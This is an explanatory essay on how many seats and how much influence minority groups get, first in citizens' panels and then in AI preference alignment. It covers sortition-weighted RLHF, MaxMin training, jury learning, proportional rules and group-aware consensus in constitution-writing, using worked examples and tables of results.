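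The number of seats a group needs to be heard may depend on the voting rule. In experiments published in 2012, the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had groups of five discuss how to distribute money. When groups decided by majority vote, women in the minority spoke less than their share, and the gap disappeared only when there were many women. When groups had to decide unanimously, the gap disappeared even with few women, perhaps because the others needed their agreement. The result may not carry over to ethnic minorities or disabled people, but it suggests that changing the voting rule can sometimes substitute for adding seats.

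Seating also matters. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have two places on a proportional panel of 40. If organisers split the panel at random into five tables of eight, there is an 82 per cent chance that each will be the only member of the group at their table, and at least three tables will have no member. Organisers could seat the two together, but then the other four tables would not hear from them. Having two at every table would require ten members, five times the group's proportional share.

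Organisers of assemblies have sometimes added members of a minority. British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform had about 160 members, and the organisers added two Indigenous people because the draw had selected none. Two was still less than a proportional share, and too few for a critical mass. For a 2001 forum on reconciliation in Australia, organisers recruited additional Indigenous participants so that more of the small groups could hear from them.

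Extra seats normally bring extra votes. If a group that makes up a twentieth of the population had ten seats on a panel of 40, it would have a quarter of the votes. Organisers who wanted only the group's knowledge could let its members speak at every table and publish their votes separately. They could also draw an ordinary panel, which would include about two members of the group, and invite the other eight as witnesses who speak but don't vote.

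A group can also meet on its own. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) describes "Diverse Voices" panels, informal sessions that bring marginalised groups into existing policy-making, as an alternative to fully public deliberation. STELA's sessions were also separate. Participants in such a meeting don't have to explain basic facts about their lives or defend them against sceptics, and nobody has to speak for the whole group. They can disagree openly, which gives organisers a better idea of how much opinion varies within the group.

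When people with first-hand knowledge of a harm meet separately, nobody else hears their discussion, and they don't learn how their proposals would affect other people. Like-minded people can also push one another towards more extreme views. A company could reduce these problems by following the separate meeting with a mixed panel, where members would present what they had agreed and disagreed about and other people could question them. If the panel rejected a warning, the company should still investigate it, because a vote can't show whether a danger is real.

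## What happens to a group's views between the survey and the model

A company can recruit the right people and listen to them carefully without changing its chatbot much. Most arguments for giving a group more influence assume that a larger share of the sample will change how the model behaves. Researchers have begun to test this by training models on different people's ratings. The effect depends heavily on how developers combine the ratings.

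### A panel matched to the US population

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) asked whether more representative raters produce a model closer to what the public wants. They paired replies in the PRISM dataset that the same person had scored differently, which gave 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. They then used LEXIMIN, a lottery designed for citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 people, the largest that could meet quotas roughly matching US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

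Sana and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one version only on the panel's comparisons. A weighted version used everyone's comparisons, but counted each person in proportion to their chance of being picked in the lottery. An unweighted version used the same comparisons without adjustment. They also trained a version on 230 people from PRISM's census-matched US sample, and kept one copy with none of this training.

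The weighted version minimises this loss:

L = (1/Z) × Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢⱼ is the model's error on person i's jth comparison. The error grows as the model moves away from the answer that person preferred. Nᵢ is the number of comparisons the person supplied, wᵢ is the person's weight, and Z is the sum of the weights. Dividing by Nᵢ stops people who supplied more comparisons from having more influence. The formula works equally well with influence weights, so a developer who wanted a group's members to count twice as much would double their wᵢ.

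Sana and colleagues measured the models against the 75 rules that came out of *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 US adults had voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, then ranked the five models' answers by how well they followed the rule. The table gives the results for the largest model. The last column shows how many of the four rival versions each version beat on average.

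| Version | People | Comparisons | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No training on ratings | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The panel version beat the unweighted version 62 per cent of the time, while the weighted version did so only 52 per cent of the time. The three versions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes, and the weighted version's small lead over the unweighted version grew with model size.

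The panel version's large lead probably has causes other than how representative its raters were. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Both versions are therefore trained toward the same mix of people, and demographics alone can't explain the gap. They trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. All versions also had the same number of training steps, so the panel version was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the weighted version only twice. When they retrained the panel version for fewer steps, it kept most of its lead, but it was still trained on each comparison about 12 times.

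The weighted version is a fairer test of representation, and its advantage was slight. Even that advantage may not be due to demographics alone, because the unweighted version also left out the division by Nᵢ. A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". Weighting did relatively better there when choosing a panel meant discarding much better data.

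### What a US yardstick can show

Researchers can use the 75 rules to test whether a model moved towards what a sample of Americans wanted in 2023, but not whether it became better for people in Kenya or India, who might have written different rules.

The American rules used to judge the models also fit the panel less well than they seem to. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. A married British Protestant could fill the same quotas as a married American one. Yet this mostly non-US panel produced a model that followed American rules better than the model trained on 230 people from PRISM's US sample. If American views had been the main cause of the improvement, the model trained on the US sample should have done at least as well.

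Another problem is that *Collective Constitutional AI* kept only rules with broad support. Such rules give little guidance on contested questions, where it matters most who is in the sample. A company that gave a minority extra influence would expect its model to depart from the general public's rules on some of these questions, which would count as a failure when the model is judged against those rules. To test whether overrepresentation works, researchers would have to collect separate judgments of the finished models from members of the overrepresented group and from other people.

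### Replacing one group's ratings with another's

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to questions about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. A model without safety filters had written the answers, so some were extremely offensive.

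With other traits held constant, men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more so than white participants did. Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time.

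Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings, for example, were no more or less emotionally aware than models trained on men's.

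So the raters' background changes the model, but the scores don't show which group's model is better, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to all of them. Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers, and they might also have seen more in the answers of the model trained on their ratings.

The effects are also small. Even replacing every man with a woman moved toxicity by only 3.5 points. If the effect is proportional, raising a group from 5 to 30 per cent of the raters would move it by about 0.9 points. Several technical choices had larger effects, as the next table shows.

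| Choice | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Use the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Use one person's rating | 14.6 |
| Use only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

A five-point scale also did better than a yes-or-no scale, which reduced toxicity by only 19.8 points. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. That is plausible, but part of the advantage may come from having more data. Keeping every rating gave the model 5,475 examples, whereas a majority vote left at most 1,761, one for each answer.

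### When a larger share changes nothing

Averaging across groups limits how much a group gains from a larger share of the ratings. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the reward model learns an average of the groups' probabilities of preferring an answer, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. *MaxMin-RLHF* proves that the gap between this reward model and the one a group would want has a lower bound proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share. Raising a group's share from 5 to 30 per cent reduces that bound by only about a quarter.

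Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the average. Strong training concentrates the model on the few answers that score best, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls preference collapse. The effect depends on β, a setting that limits how much training can change the model. If two answers, A and B, start out equally likely and a share p of the ratings favours A, a fully trained model will give A with odds of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With β at 1, the model gives A as often as raters prefer it. Sana and colleagues used 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power.

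In the running example, 80 per cent of a 5 per cent group and 40 per cent of everyone else support a rule, so overall support is 42 per cent. With β at 0.1, the model would follow the rule about 4 per cent of the time. If the group supplied 30 per cent of the raters and nobody applied population weights, measured support would rise to 52 per cent and the model would follow the rule about 69 per cent of the time.

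Now suppose all the group's members want the chatbot to mention religious comfort when users write about grief, and nobody else does. If they made up 5 per cent of the raters, the chatbot would practically never mention it, and even at 30 per cent it would do so only about once in 5,000 answers. Real training usually produces less extreme results, but a larger share still makes a big difference when it changes which view has the majority, and very little otherwise.

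Having its preferences overridden can be worse for a group when the model acts as an agent. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) warns that a single reward model guiding every step of a task can override the same minority preferences repeatedly. The paper proposes keeping different kinds of preference separate during training.

### Protecting the worst-off group

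MaxMin training, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, also keeps groups separate. The developer sorts raters into groups, by known traits or by patterns in their answers, and builds a reward model for each group. Training then improves the model for whichever group currently has the lowest score, so a group's influence no longer depends on its size. A penalty discourages changing the model too much.

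In the grief example, if both sides care equally, the best compromise is to mention religious comfort half the time, which is ten times the group's share of the population. Anyone who believes in equal representation will object, and so might someone who believes in proportional stakes, since the method ignores how many people are on each side. The result also depends heavily on how the groups are drawn. If a developer counted three denominations as separate groups, each would have its own claim to protection. So would people who enjoy cruelty, if the sorting picked them out as a group.

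Ratings show how much a group prefers one answer to another, but not how satisfied it is overall, so a developer who wants to know which group is worst off has to assume a common starting point for comparing them.

MaxMin training also needs enough data from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested it on film reviews, with a simulated majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the ratings before its results were roughly as good as the majority's. With fewer ratings, the method protected an inaccurate estimate of the minority's preferences.

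The 20 per cent figure is not a general rule. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings from that group, so a group that makes up 5 per cent of a huge dataset may be large enough. With 1,000 raters, increasing the group from 50 members to 200 would halve the error. Oversampling here does what a survey statistician would want, improving knowledge of the group without changing its influence, which the method has already fixed.

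Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a cheaper remedy: use everybody's ratings to learn the preferences that groups share, and each group's own ratings to learn only how it differs. They tried this on maths tutoring, with a simulated minority that mainly wanted guiding questions and a majority that mainly wanted brief answers. When the minority supplied 5 per cent of the ratings, its average score was 0.29 with this method and 0.14 with ordinary MaxMin training, compared with 0.41 for a model with perfect information about its preferences. At 20 per cent, ordinary MaxMin training did slightly better (0.30 against 0.27). Using the majority's ratings helps most when a group has supplied little data, and may blur the group's distinctive preferences once it has supplied more.

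### Juries and proportional shares

Developers can also decide openly how much influence each group should have. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The developer then allots seats on an imaginary jury, for example three of 12 to members of a targeted group. A program repeatedly fills the seats with suitable raters, predicts their verdicts, averages each jury's verdicts, and reports the median of those averages.

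Suppose members of the group would rate an insult 4 out of 4 for toxicity and everyone else would rate it 1. A proportional jury would average 1.15, and a jury with three seats for the group would average 1.75. The developer could give the group more seats for insults than for political questions without recruiting anyone new, so the method suits claims to extra representation that vary from norm to norm. But it still depends on who was sampled. If the dataset contains only two members of the group, the program will predict the same two people's ratings every time.

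Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), objects to letting the same majority win on every prompt. If 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent like them, emojis will lose every vote when each prompt is decided separately. Peters would track raters across prompts and give more weight to those who have often lost, using a voting rule that the mathematician Phragmén proposed in 1894. If 30 per cent of voters always have at least one answer they all approve, this rule guarantees that they approve the winning answer at least 30 per cent of the time.

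For the 5 per cent group, this would mean religious comfort on about five grief prompts in 100. But Peters warns that the proportions could be lost later, when developers fit the reward model or train against it. If religious comfort is the preferred answer on only five of 100 similar prompts, a single reward model will score the majority's answer higher, and strong training will reduce the five to almost none.

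Keeping several reward models can avoid this. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) learn a mixture of reward models from the disagreements in the data, and each model produces its own version of the chatbot. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which rating or which groups exist. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* likewise aims to make a model's behaviour proportional to the distribution of opinion among raters. Both approaches depend on the raters being a representative sample. If a company oversampled a group and left out the population weights, the group's influence would match its share of the sample, which is larger than its share of the population.

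Giving each view a proportional share of a model's answers isn't always desirable. If five answers in 100 are religious, they may go to users who don't want them. It would also be a bad compromise for a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice 5 per cent of the time because 5 per cent of raters liked it. Where users can choose a setting, it makes more sense to give each person the answer they prefer.

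### Rules that every opinion group accepts

*Collective Constitutional AI* used written rules instead of ratings, and scored each proposed rule by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

The software estimates the probability that a random member of each opinion group agrees with a statement, then multiplies these probabilities to get the statement's score. With two groups, if 90 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If nobody in one group agrees, the score is zero, however large the other group is.

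This comes close to giving every group a veto. In the grief example, a rule in favour of religious comfort and a rule against it would both score zero. The constitution would have no rule on the subject, and the model's behaviour would depend on the rest of its training.

The protection applies only to groups that the software identifies. It groups people by how they vote, not by age or ethnicity, and in this project it found two groups. Suppose 10 per cent of a 5 per cent minority and 95 per cent of everyone else support a rule. If the software treats the minority as a separate group, the score is 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.10, and the rule fails. If it puts the minority in an opinion group with a third of the population, the score is about 0.78 and the rule would pass, since the lowest score that got a rule into the constitution was 0.723.

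Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the 95 most popular ideas from the public to make the two documents comparable. No theory supported this cut-off, and a longer constitution would have included more contested rules.

The team trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Different rules can therefore produce a different model, but the experiment compared the public's rules with a company's, so it doesn't show what would have happened with a different sample of the public.

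### One small group under four methods

The next table shows the grief example under four methods, assuming that both sides care equally, training is strong, and the consensus software recognises the group.

| Method | Religious answers per 100, with 50 members among 1,000 raters | With 300 members and no population weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Almost none | Almost none |
| MaxMin | About 50, if the group's reward model is accurate | About 50, more reliably |
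| Proportional, with several reward models | 5 | 30 |
| Group-aware consensus | No rule either way | No rule either way |

How a company combines the survey answers can therefore matter much more than how many of a group's members are in the sample. A campaign that won a group six times as many places might achieve nothing if it ignored how the answers were combined.

### What a summary leaves out

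Views can also disappear when a company shortens what people told it. OpenAI's 2025 survey asked participants what a good answer to each prompt should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the responses into two lists of criteria. The full list has about 15 criteria per prompt. The short list has at most four, which are those with the highest average ratings that don't conflict with each other. Hitzig and colleagues say the short list often reflects the participants' dominant views.

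One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The published example of the full list has 13 criteria, including a request to explain the Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The criteria on the short list are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Religion isn't mentioned, so someone who read only the short list wouldn't know that anyone had wanted the religious context.

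Standard tests of accuracy won't detect this loss, because a summary can describe the average participant accurately and still leave out a minority. In a follow-up study, the full list correctly predicted the crowd's overall ranking in 75 per cent of comparisons between new answers, and the short list did so in 76 per cent.

Oversampling does help at an earlier stage. About 17 people judged each prompt, so if they were a random sample, a group making up 5 per cent of the population would be absent from about 42 per cent of the prompts. If the group supplied 30 per cent of the participants, it would be absent from fewer than 1 per cent, so its criteria would at least reach the full list.

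The scoring rule for that list gives individuals some extra influence. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, so one person's 10 out of 10 counts as much as an average of 5 from 16 people. Nobody made a moral argument for that ratio. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that every way of combining the ratings favours some idea of alignment over others.

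Similar decisions shaped the public's constitution. Participants and organisers supplied more than 1,100 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. It also merged similar statements so that repeating an idea wouldn't give it extra weight. These choices were sensible, but a moderator who doesn't understand a small group's concern could easily mistake it for nonsense or a duplicate.

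The developer can still reject views that survive these steps, as OpenAI's reviewers did with some of the changes its survey suggested. Coyne points out that a representative set of raters doesn't guarantee that the reward model will properly reflect their views. Companies could show what was lost by publishing what each group asked for, which requests the summary kept, and the final rule.

### Choosing a remedy that fits the claim

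Oversampling is only one way to respond to a group's claim, and often not the best.

| Remedy | What it changes | The claim it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling with population weights | How well the company knows the group's views | First-hand knowledge | The majority can still outvote the group |
| Influence weights | The combined result | A larger stake | Somebody has to measure the stakes |
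| Separate reporting | What the company and the public can see | Knowledge of a harm or of where a rule fails | The company can ignore the report |
| Veto over a particular norm | Whether a rule can take effect | A right, or having to obey a rule that binds only the group | It can block a rule but not create one |

Someone who reports a coded insult or an unclear guideline needs someone to investigate the report, not extra votes. Giving their group more weight could even do harm, because the weight would apply to all the group's opinions, including those on subjects it knows no better than anyone else.

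Influence weights suit people who have more at stake, since stake-weighted voting is meant to change the result. The weights may have to be large. In the running example, the rule would win majority support only if each member of the 5 per cent group counted more than 6.3 times as much as another person. In the grief example, the figure is 19. Weights that large are justified only if the stakes differ as much, so a developer should calculate the weight at which the result changes before choosing the weights, and publish both.

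Large weights on a proportional sample make the result depend on very few people, so combining the remedies is safer. The company can oversample the group to learn its views, then set the group's influence separately.

Giving a group a veto makes sense when a rule threatens a right, as with sexual images of real people, or applies only to that group. But if many groups hold vetoes over many norms, they will block most proposals. If 20 groups each objected to one proposal in ten, independently of one another, only about 12 per cent would survive. A veto also favours the existing rule, which may be the one that harms the group.

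Vetoes work better with written rules than with ratings, because people can't object to a norm that nobody has stated. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. But models don't always follow their written rules, so a group with a veto would also need access to the trained model before release to check whether the behaviour it had rejected was still there.
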